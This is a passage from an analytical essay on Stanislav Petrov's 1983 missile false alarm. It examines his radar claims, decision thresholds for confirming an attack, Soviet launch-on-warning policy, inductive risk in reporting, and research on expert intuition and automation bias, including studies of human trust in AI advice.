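Radar silence was also more useful to Petrov's superiors than to him, because they received the radar data and he did not. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, played down Petrov's decision for this reason. He said in the Associated Press article that the Los Angeles Times carried that the Soviet leadership would have waited for the radars before retaliating anyway. Podvig thinks it would have waited even longer, until there were nuclear explosions. On either view, the leaders would have had a chance to check the warning against the radar data before launching.

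### Why did Petrov mention the radars?

Petrov's claim about the radars is hard to reconcile with this timing. It comes from two newspaper articles, both of which give it in the reporter's words. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that he said the radars "showed no evidence of an attack", while the Associated Press reported in 2015 that his decision reflected the fact that ground radar "could not confirm a launch". The difference matters because a radar's silence is evidence against an attack only if the radar should have detected a missile, and one that "could not confirm a launch" may have been unable to detect anything that far away.

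Podvig's list of Petrov's reasons includes the improbability of a surprise attack, the small number of missiles and the doubtful reliability of a new system, but not the radars. This omission is not strong evidence that the radars played no part, because Podvig might have left them out even if they did. He says only that there were "several factors", and he also leaves out the visual operators, although he mentions their check two sentences earlier.

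The Washington Post clearly means ground stations, because it describes installations that search for missiles rising above the horizon. The claim is therefore hard to explain as garbled wording like the BBC's "satellite radar operators".

The over-the-horizon radars could in principle have detected an attack in time to check the satellite alarm. According to PIR Center, the main warning centre checked satellite alarms against other equipment, which a footnote identifies as those radars. But if they would have detected, say, one attack in five, their silence would have lowered the odds of an attack by only about a fifth. Petrov also described the radars he had in mind as more reliable than the satellites, and nobody seems to have thought that of the over-the-horizon type, which had disappointed its builders.

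If Petrov meant ordinary ground radar, he might have taken much longer to decide than he remembered. He would have had excellent evidence from a source that did not share the satellite's faults, but he would have had to keep headquarters waiting for at least 15 minutes, half the missiles' flight time, to get it. Every account gives a shorter time, and PIR Center quotes him telling the Russian news agency TASS that he called "two minutes later". Two minutes from the first siren would barely leave room for five launch reports. He may have counted from the last siren, which would fit the time of under five minutes that he gave in 1999.

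The wait afterwards is also evidence against a late decision. If Petrov had called at 15 minutes and then waited the 23 minutes he described to the BBC, the wait would have ended at 38 minutes, well after the first warheads should have landed. The 15-minute wait he gave in 2004 would fit, but only with a decision later than any he ever described. His 50-50 estimate would also be odd if he had already seen the radars stay empty. If that cut the odds of an attack twentyfold and left them even, they must have started at about 20 to 1, so he would have had to be about 95 percent sure of an attack beforehand.

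Petrov may have treated the lack of radar confirmation as evidence against an attack. An officer under pressure could hear that the radars were clear and feel reassured, without considering that they could not have detected missiles yet. This would be a real mistake, because the radars would also be clear five minutes into a genuine attack. The size of the mistake depends on how much weight he gave them. If he cut the odds of an attack twentyfold, fifteen minutes too early, and still ended at 50-50, then his other evidence should have left him about 95% sure that the missiles were real.

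Petrov knew how the system worked, so he is less likely to have made such a crude error. The Associated Press article mentions the delay in the same sentence as his trust in the radars, so either he or the reporter knew about it. It is more believable that he read too much into the lack of confirmation. His job was to say whether the attack was genuine, and the lack of confirmation was a good reason not to say that it was, but not a reason to tell headquarters, as he did, that the system had malfunctioned.

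His memory most likely merged the decision with the relief that followed it. If headquarters told him, ten minutes or more after his call, that the radar screens were still empty, that news would have been the first strong independent sign that he was right. By 1999 he had known the outcome for 16 years, and he could easily have misremembered something he learned at minute 15 as a reason for his decision at minute five. The 15-minute wait he described in 2004 fits this quite well, because it would have ended at minute 20, about when all five missiles should have been in view.

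Petrov's BBC interview fits this account less well. There he said his relief came 23 minutes after the call, and he was convinced because nothing had happened, not because the radars were clear. An officer who began at even odds and trusted the radars should have lowered his estimate of an attack to about 5 percent several minutes earlier. Perhaps nobody told Petrov the radars were clear, or perhaps a 5 percent chance of attack was still too high for him to feel relieved.

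If Petrov later remembered the radar evidence as coming earlier than it did, he made no mistake about it that night, but it also gave him no support when he picked up the phone. His case for a false alarm then rested on the number of missiles, his doubts about the system, his belief that a surprise attack made no sense, and the fact that a few operators had looked at a sunlit strip of America and seen no missiles rising.

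## Deciding what to report: the costs of the two errors

Petrov remembered thinking the alarm was as likely to be real as false, yet he told headquarters it was false. "I can't tell" would have described his belief more accurately. His report makes more sense as a choice between two possible mistakes, one of which he thought was worse.

### Belief, report and action

Petrov's belief about how likely an attack was should have depended only on the evidence. In deciding what to report to headquarters, he could reasonably also consider the consequences of the report, so what he said might differ from what he believed. The people above him decided whether to act, for example by alerting the forces or launching missiles.

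He had four options:

- He could confirm the attack, as the protocol required once the target had passed the computer's checks.
- He could deny it by reporting a malfunction, as he did.
- He could report doubt, saying that the computer showed five launches, that his crew had found no fault, that the visual operators saw no missiles, and that it could be either.
- He could wait for more evidence before saying anything.

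The system had already alerted headquarters automatically, so Petrov could not have held back the alarm by waiting. Until he gave his assessment, his superiors' only information came from the computer.

### The threshold for confirming an attack

Suppose first that he can only confirm or deny. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of a false confirmation and D the cost of a false denial. If correct reports cost nothing, then:

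expected cost of confirming = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of denying = p × D

Confirming has the lower expected cost when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

p / (1 − p) > F / D

An officer should confirm an attack when the odds of one exceed the harm of a false confirmation divided by the harm of a false denial. The decision threshold is the probability of an attack at which the odds equal this ratio. If a false confirmation is nine times as harmful as a false denial, the threshold is 90 percent. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is 50 percent, and if a false denial is nine times as harmful, it is 10 percent.

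At 50-50 odds, denying is the better choice only if a false confirmation is the worse error. If a false confirmation is nine times as bad as a missed attack, confirming at those odds has nine times the expected harm of denying. An officer who thought it worse to miss a real attack should have confirmed on the same evidence. Petrov gave conflicting accounts in interviews of whether he thought about the consequences at all. If he didn't, and the evidence really seemed evenly balanced to him, he had no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

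His estimate is also hard to reach from the figures in the earlier sections, which were a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack, a likelihood ratio of 0.04 for the small number of missiles, and a likelihood ratio of about 0.306 for the visual operators' report. Their product is about 0.0116. To reach even odds, Petrov would have had to think an attack that night about 86 times as likely as a false alarm of this kind. If he expected such a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, he must have put the chance of an attack that night at about 8 percent, a rate that would have made war almost certain within two months.

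The earlier figures were invented, so they can't prove that Petrov misjudged the odds. They do show that his decision may have been right even if missing a real attack was much worse than confirming a false one. In the original worked example, the probability of an attack after the operators' report was about 0.1 percent. Denying the attack was then the better choice unless missing a real one was more than about 860 times as bad as confirming a false one. At Petrov's own estimate of 50-50, the better choice depends on which error is worse.

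### Would Soviet leaders have launched on a warning?

The harm from a false confirmation depends on how the leaders would have responded to it. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command and control, held that they would have retaliated if told that an attack was under way and given only a couple of minutes to decide. He described the entire Soviet system of 1983, not just the Kremlin, as ready to expect an attack and respond very quickly. The fear of a surprise attack that year is good evidence that the leaders might have believed a warning, but weaker evidence that they would have launched before anything had exploded.

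Soviet spending also seemed to support this view. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union had built a large warning system and put disproportionate effort into land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which were vulnerable to attack. Western observers assumed that a country with such missiles must plan to use them in a first strike or as soon as it received a warning.

Dvorkin, the retired general who played down Petrov's role, thinks the leaders would have waited for the radars. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), he treats launch on warning as a real option for Russia, but writes that a decision comes only after the radars have reported. The satellites could show where missiles had taken off and how large the attack might be, but not where the missiles were heading. He adds that no sensible leader would launch immediately on a report of one or several missiles. But he also warns that nobody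 can guarantee a reasonable decision within minutes, under stress and in a crisis, and he urged both presidents to give up launch on warning.

Podvig goes further and argues that the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended a deep second strike, which means absorbing an attack and then retaliating with the surviving forces. The Soviet Union considered launch on warning then and rejected it. In peacetime, its systems physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders unblocked them with a preliminary command. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of explosions.

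According to Podvig, even if all three levels of command above Petrov had believed the alarm, the most drastic result would have been a preliminary command, which only the national leaders could have authorised.

Podvig relies heavily on people who knew the system from the inside. One of them, Gennady Khromov, had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. He wrote that the leaders could order a launch only after the first nuclear explosions on their territory. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a more limited claim in 2006, saying that neither superpower would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement is consistent with both Dvorkin's account and Podvig's.

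The way Soviet officers handled other alarms also supports Podvig. In January 1978, training data that simulated a Chinese attack set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. In March 1979, the system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to activate the launch procedure. The 1978 alarm came from a radar site, so a radar warning alone was not enough to start the procedure. But the early-warning army cancelled that alarm before the supposed impact, so it doesn't show what the leaders would have done if it had stood.

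The Soviet Union's massive programme to harden its forces, begun in the early 1980s, is further evidence. It was meant to let missiles take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. A country that expected to launch before the first warhead landed would have had much less reason to pay for this.

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) provides the main evidence against Podvig. Hines interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and concluded that the military would have preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about succeeding. The military therefore prepared extensively both to launch on tactical warning and to retaliate only after being hit.

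These findings conflict less than they seem. A country can prepare an option without relying on it, and Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning. Some of the disagreement may also come from translation. Soviet planners had one term for a strike launched before any warhead had landed and another, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, for a strike ordered after the first explosions while the attack continued. Some Western writers translate the second term as "launch on warning", which is wrong under Khromov's definitions. Hines's witnesses may have been describing preparations for either kind of strike.

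The leaders might also have hesitated for personal reasons. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 command exercise. The leaders had heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When someone then asked Leonid Brezhnev, the General Secretary, to push a button, he "trembled" and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. This is one man's recollection, and Brezhnev had died before the 1983 alarm.

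Podvig's account is the best supported of the three because it explains the command procedures, the earlier alarms and the hardening programme. But it describes how the system was designed to work, and the leaders never faced a warning that every level had confirmed.

### What the dispute does to the threshold

If the leaders would have waited, a false confirmation is less dangerous. A false denial is also less harmful, because the leaders depend less on an early report. The threshold can therefore move in either direction. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a nuclear war started by mistake counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless alert counts as 1.

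| What the leaders would do | Chance that a false confirmation leads to a launch | Cost of a false confirmation | Cost of a false denial | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate when told of an attack | 1 in 2 | 501 | 50 | 91% |
| Wait for the radars | 1 in 100 | 11 | 5 | 69% |
| Wait for explosions | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 5 | 18% |

A false denial does the most harm in the top row, because leaders who plan to launch before impact could lose many of their missiles if the warning comes late. In the other two rows, the radars would probably reveal the mistake, and the surviving forces could still retaliate.

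If the odds of a real attack are 50-50, an officer should deny the attack in the first two cases but confirm it in the third. Podvig's account makes Petrov's decision less momentous but also harder to justify at the odds he gave. If a confirmation could have led only to a preliminary command, it would have been a fairly low-risk precaution. A denial might have delayed that command, and the missiles could not have been launched without it.

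The 18 percent threshold depends on a preliminary command being almost harmless, which it may not have been. The command would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A second error could then have been much more dangerous. If a needless preliminary command does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 50 percent.

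Petrov could not have been certain how his leaders would react. An officer in that position should average the costs of each error over the possible reactions and calculate the threshold from those averages, rather than average the thresholds themselves. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the leaders would retaliate when told of an attack and a 90 percent chance that they would wait for explosions. A false confirmation then costs about 51 units on average and a false denial 9.5, so the threshold for confirming is 84 percent. Even a small chance that Blair was right is therefore enough to justify denying the attack when a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely.

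The number of missiles affects how serious a false denial would be, as well as how likely the alarm is to be real. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate, so falsely denying that attack would have been less serious than falsely denying one with hundreds. If a false denial of a massive attack did ten times as much harm, the threshold in the top row would fall from 91 percent to 50 percent. An officer could therefore deny an alarm showing five missiles and confirm one showing hundreds without contradicting himself, even if he thought both equally likely to be real.

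A false denial can do harm even though retaliation can't save the people whom the incoming missiles will kill. A warning can help leaders reach shelter or get forces out of danger. The threat of retaliation also deters attacks only if the enemy expects the warning system to work. A state therefore has good reason to want officers who will confirm a real attack. An individual officer has less reason to confirm a doubtful one, since the Americans would never have learned what Petrov's threshold for confirming an attack was.

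The consequences of the two errors may be different today. Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines refer to "reliable data" on launches, which Podvig sees as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone, though not that it prefers to. He thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same, because the Soviet reasons for avoiding launch on warning still apply. But if leaders have become even slightly more likely to act on a warning, a false confirmation is more dangerous than it was. Someone must also decide whether the data are reliable, as Petrov did.

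### Should a subordinate weigh the stakes?

Even if the costs justified reporting a false alarm, Petrov may not have been the person who should have weighed them. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, Petrov could not have confirmed or denied the attack without deciding, at least implicitly, how bad each mistake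 would be.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single standard for calling it "safe" suits both uses. Petrov's superiors also had several decisions to make, including whether to alert the forces, call the leaders and recommend a preliminary command. They could have used a probability for all of these, but a report of "attack" or "malfunction" gave them one answer for decisions that needed different thresholds.

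Rudner had anticipated this reply. Someone who reports a probability of 50 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 50 percent, and that can be a mistake too. This was a practical problem for Petrov, who had only minutes to settle on a number. But a rough estimate would have given headquarters more information than a flat denial, because it would have shown how unsure he was.

Heather Douglas pointed out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that judgements about error also enter before anyone draws a conclusion. Her examples include studies of dioxin, in which specialists looking at the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours because they had to decide how to classify the doubtful ones. At Serpukhov-15, the visual operators had to decide how faint a flash to count as a missile, and the programmers how close a match to rate "highest". Even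 if Petrov had given a number, his report would still have depended on some of these judgements.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a person requires, but not to take the place of evidence. Petrov could properly have reasoned that he needed better evidence before confirming an attack because a false confirmation might start a war. But it would have been wishful thinking to reason that the missiles must not be real because war would be terrible.

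The first line of reasoning justifies refusing to confirm the warning, but not reporting that the system had malfunctioned. A 50 percent chance is hardly enough to support that claim. Petrov's call is easier to defend as a recommendation to treat the alarm as false, but his superiors may not have understood it that way, because the words he remembered using described the state of the equipment.

Blum and Paté-Cornell give a different answer to the question of whose values should count. In their model of warning decisions, the analyst uses her leader's costs and attitude to risk rather than her own. They assume that the analyst's preferences match the leader's, and leave cases where they differ to further study.

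Petrov's protocol can be seen as an attempt to weigh the two errors for him. People with more authority and more time had decided in advance that the duty officer should follow the computer. If he applied his own threshold whenever he disagreed, the leaders could no longer know what a confirmation or a denial meant. This is a serious argument for obedience, but the protocol also assumed that the computer was reliable enough to follow. Petrov had reasons to doubt that, and his superiors could consider them only if he passed them on. Reporting his doubts would have shown more respect for their right to decide than either confirming or denying the attack.

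### Caution counted twice

When several people handle the same warning, each may allow for the stakes without knowing that the others have done so. Suppose everyone agrees that a false confirmation is nine times as bad as a false denial, so the leaders should act only if the odds of an attack are above 9 to 1. If Petrov allows for this by dividing the odds by nine before he reports them, a general who takes the reported odds at face value and applies the same threshold will act only if Petrov's original odds were above 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8 percent.

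If the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces also divide the odds by nine, the original odds must exceed 6,561 to 1, a probability of about 99.98 percent, before the General Staff acts. Nobody chose this threshold, and adding another command post would raise it further.

A yes-or-no report can hide caution in the same way. If a general takes "malfunction" to mean that Petrov is 90 percent sure of a false alarm, he will put the odds of an attack at 1 to 9, even though Petrov's own odds were even.

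Hidden adjustments made out of caution can be dangerous when the possible action is a nuclear launch, because they can also make an attack look more likely. In an organisation that fears missing an attack more than anything else, two officers might each multiply the odds by nine to be safe. Leaders would then see a 10 percent chance of an attack reported as 90 percent. They can correct for an adjustment in either direction only if they know about it, so it is safer for each level to pass on the evidence and for the consequences of each error to be weighed only once, by whoever chooses the action.

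American procedure divided responsibility for responding to a warning as well as for judging it. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command could order bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start engines at his own discretion, even if the data were ambiguous. A threat assessment conference could take further steps to protect the forces, such as launching airborne command posts.

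Each step can have its own threshold. If leaving the bombers to be destroyed is 99 times as bad as starting the engines needlessly, the controller should give the order at a 1 percent chance of attack, without having to claim that the attack is real. Petrov had no such order to give, because the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on high alert. The nearest Soviet equivalent, the preliminary command, could not be given without the national leaders.

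### When waiting is worth the minutes

An officer who is unsure can also delay his report in the hope of learning more. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst repeatedly compares the expected cost of alerting now with that of alerting later. Waiting avoids a premature alert, but every response needs a minimum time, and an alert that leaves less time than that counts as a missed alert.

They illustrate this with Pearl Harbor. They assign a loss of 1 to a successful surprise attack on Oahu and 0.00001 to an alert, and assume that the American forces need two days' notice. The analyst starts on 27 November 1941 and hears no radio signals from the Japanese aircraft carriers. Every 12 hours she uses this silence to update the probability of an attack. Under the model, an alert is warranted on 2 December, when the chance of an attack within two days is still too small to see on their graph.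 Even a tiny chance justifies an alert because the loss from an attack is 100,000 times larger. They admit that the loss values come only from their own sense of history, and the recommendation is very sensitive to these values.

Their threshold does not apply to Petrov's decision. They assume that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. This was reasonable for 1941, when American commanders considered war with Japan inevitable. In September 1983, an attack was not inevitable, and a false confirmation could have led to one.

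Their approach to waiting is more useful. New evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the report and would arrive while the report still mattered. Suppose Petrov thinks an attack and a false alarm are equally likely, and waits three more minutes to see whether the computer reports more launches. He expects it to do so in 80 percent of attacks and 40 percent of false alarms. More launches would raise the probability of an attack to 67 percent, and no further launches would lower it to 25 percent. If his threshold for reporting an attack is 90 percent, he will report a false alarm either way, so waiting gains him nothing. If his threshold is 50 percent, he will report an attack if more launches appear and a false alarm if they don't, and his chance of error falls from 50 percent to 30 percent.

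Radar evidence could have changed the report at either threshold, but it would have come much later. A 1975 American study found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch (cited in National Security Archive, 2019). If Soviet missiles needed the same time, leaders who wanted to launch before impact had to decide by about minute 23 of a 30-minute flight. A first radar report at minute 15 would have left them eight minutes to decide, and clear evidence at minute 20 would have left them three.

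Podvig doubts that such a plan was practical for the Soviet Union. He noted in 2003 that the radar network also had gaps to the north and north-west, though he thought a massive attack could not have avoided every radar. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation might therefore never have received it for a small attack.

Leaders who planned to wait for explosions had much less to lose by waiting for the radars, because their surviving forces could still retaliate. They were therefore under less pressure to use their missiles before losing them. American critics of launching under attack also wanted to avoid this pressure. One critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could make up his mind to retaliate in minutes, but argued that American policy should not force him to decide so fast. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) adds the risk that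 cyberattacks could cause false alerts, a more recent reason for taking time.

Petrov would have gained little by waiting for the radars, since their data went to his superiors. A report of doubt would have been useful if it had led them to wait. If a false confirmation costs 9 units and a false denial costs 1, denying the attack at 50-50 odds has an expected cost of 0.5. If his superiors had responded to a report of doubt by choosing at random between confirming and denying the attack, the expected cost would have been 2.5.

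Suppose instead that they would have waited for radars that miss 5 percent of attacks and wrongly show missiles in 1 percent of false alarms. The expected cost then falls to 0.07, plus any harm from the delay. The advantage over denial is smaller than these figures suggest, because the radar crews would still have kept watching after a denial and could have corrected it. But officers who knew that Petrov was unsure would have been better prepared for missiles to appear on their screens.

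Reporting doubt would have been risky if, as Blair feared, the leaders were ready to retaliate as soon as they believed a warning. But headquarters was apparently already calling Petrov for information, so he could have described his doubts at once and called again when he had made up his mind.

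## Expert intuition, trust in automation, and luck

The "funny feeling" that Petrov described to The Washington Post may have been just a guess, or it may have been an expert's sense that something was wrong, even though he couldn't yet say what.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such feelings deserve trust. Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein for showing how well it can serve experienced people. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they reported that they agreed on most of the question.

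### When a gut feeling is a skill

Klein and two colleagues had studied the commanders of fire crews, who have no time to list their options and compare them. The researchers expected each commander to weigh two courses of action, but most considered only one. Klein explained this with the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a type he knows from years of fighting fires.
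2. This brings a plausible course of action to mind.
3. He imagines carrying it out in the situation he is facing.
4. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it, and if he can't easily fix it, he tries the next most plausible action.

Petrov's decision looks similar, except that he was testing explanations rather than courses of action. The first explanation, from the computer, was an attack. He imagined how an attack would unfold, judged that it would not begin with only five missiles, and turned to a second explanation, a malfunction. But the fire commanders could draw on more than a decade of fires when they imagined what would happen, whereas Petrov had never seen an American attack and got his idea of one from superiors who hadn't either.

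Kahneman's scepticism began in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident when assessing new candidates.

Both men accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back what the expert has stored in memory. They conclude that people develop this skill only if their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can meet both conditions, because infants developing an infection show early signs and blood tests later reveal who was ill. A stock trader can't meet the first, because any public sign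 that a share was about to rise would already have affected its price.

### What a warning officer can learn

An officer can learn how his warning system fails, because alarms are common and he soon finds out that they were false when no warheads arrive. Petrov had a better opportunity to learn than most officers, since he also worked on the software. He might have recognised this alarm as false if it had resembled an earlier malfunction, but he mentions no such resemblance in any of his accounts, and sunlight reflected at that angle may never have caused an alarm before.

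Petrov had no comparable experience of attacks. The satellites had observed American test launches, so he may have known what one real missile looked like, but no officer had watched a nuclear attack begin. Similarly, a nurse who had cared only for healthy infants would know many of the ways they can look ill, but that would not make her good at spotting a sick one.

An officer's feedback can also mislead him. Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for a setting in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A warning officer can't make his predictions come true this way, but his record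 can still make his judgment look better than it is, because if he dismisses every alarm, he will be right every time until the first real attack.

Professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Petrov's reasons divide in a similar way. He was an expert on the software, but the reason he stressed most was a prediction about how the United States would start a war, which was closer to an intelligence analyst's job.

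Petrov's feeling could still have come from skill. Researchers in Klein's field studied nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. The researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital. A skilled expert might therefore give incomplete and changing explanations, as Petrov did, but so might someone who had guessed and looked for reasons later. Because there was only one alarm of this kind, nobody could check Petrov's cues the way the researchers had checked the nurses'.

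Confidence would not have shown that Petrov's judgment was right. Kahneman and Klein write that a correct intuition feels no different from a mistaken one. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is repetitive and weak. Petrov avoided this mistake, since he had five matching reports from one satellite and still put the odds at 50-50.

Kahneman and Klein also count the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a sign of real expertise. Petrov's gut feeling may have been this kind of recognition. If so, it was a good reason to be careful but not evidence of a malfunction, because a real attack would have been even less familiar.

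### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map.

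Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave them instructions. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They believed the aid was fallible, estimating on average that 82 percent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 percent.

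The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. An organisation that looked only at the total would rightly conclude that the computer helped, but might not notice that its staff had become much worse at handling the rare failures.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error, which suggests that the number of people in Petrov's hall was not in itself a safeguard. Telling students that they must verify the instructions did not help significantly, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias made fewer errors of commission (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

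These students had little practice and nothing at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of those attempts, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Petrov seems to have felt strongly accountable, since he told the BBC that he knew "nobody would be able to correct my mistake". However, the researchers noticed the pattern among the pilots only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

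The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This supports the suspicion that Petrov may have honestly misremembered the lack of radar confirmation as a reason for his decision.

Unlike Petrov, the 80 students in the experiment had perfectly accurate gauges next to the faulty instructions, so following the aid was clearly a mistake. An officer who confirmed the attack that night might have trusted the computer too much, or he might have given it reasonable weight and lacked strong evidence against it.

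### Soldiers, civilians and advice from AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, performed a military task. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the AI or analyst as either well tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

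People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of a technology become overconfident about it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more. Petrov knew his system very well, so by this pattern he would have been less likely to defer to it.

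However, the study measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Participants also identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than chance, so it was sensible for them to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the others. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

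The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested as when told that it was still in testing. This made little difference to the civilians. An officer using a system as new as Petrov's ought to respond as the cadets did.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, about the same as the civilians. This figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. The number of trials suggests that the count includes every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should then have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those 229 trials their first answer was probably right and the advice agreed with it.

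The experiment provides some evidence that military education can reduce automation bias, but it did not test which part of that education helped. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did, and most were not American. The cadets were future officers who earned a tiny amount of course credit and could check an easy answer by looking at the picture again. An officer facing a missile warning has more time and far more at stake, but often has no picture to check.

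Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can cause the same errors by ordering people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the procedure, not with the operator's psychology. The Soviet protocol fits this description well, because it required the duty officer to follow the computer even if he had noticed and understood the contrary evidence.

### Alarms that people stop believing

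People can also learn to ignore a machine. Under Bayes' rule, an officer who hears many false alarms should trust the next one less. He makes a mistake only if he stops examining alarms because he assumes they are false. Distrust can also make people check more carefully. In the experiment with 80 students, those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

Suppose an officer has handled 200 alarms and all of them were false. The rule of thumb used earlier to put an upper limit on the chance of an attack lets him be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1.5 percent of alarms are real. A 1.5 percent chance of a nuclear attack is far too high to ignore, so his experience of alarms can't justify dismissing the next one unexamined, though he may have other grounds for thinking an attack very unlikely.

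Daily experience still encourages crews to ignore alarms, because responding to false ones disrupts their sleep and work, while ignoring every alarm does no harm until an attack comes. The officers who are worst at detecting attacks could therefore have the calmest and most efficient control room for years.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and he heard from the visual operators, so he did not ignore the alarm. But weariness with false alarms could have contributed to his feeling that this one was false too. If it did, he probably would not have known, because people are rarely aware of where their intuitions come from.

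### The crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an Iranian fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, among the most advanced in the Navy, showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

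Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They use the case to show that distrusting an algorithm can be as harmful as trusting it too much. I think "misreading" describes the error better than "distrust". The crew members who reported a descent were in a battle, expected an attack from the air, and took the data to show one. They do not seem to have decided that the computer was wrong about the altitude.

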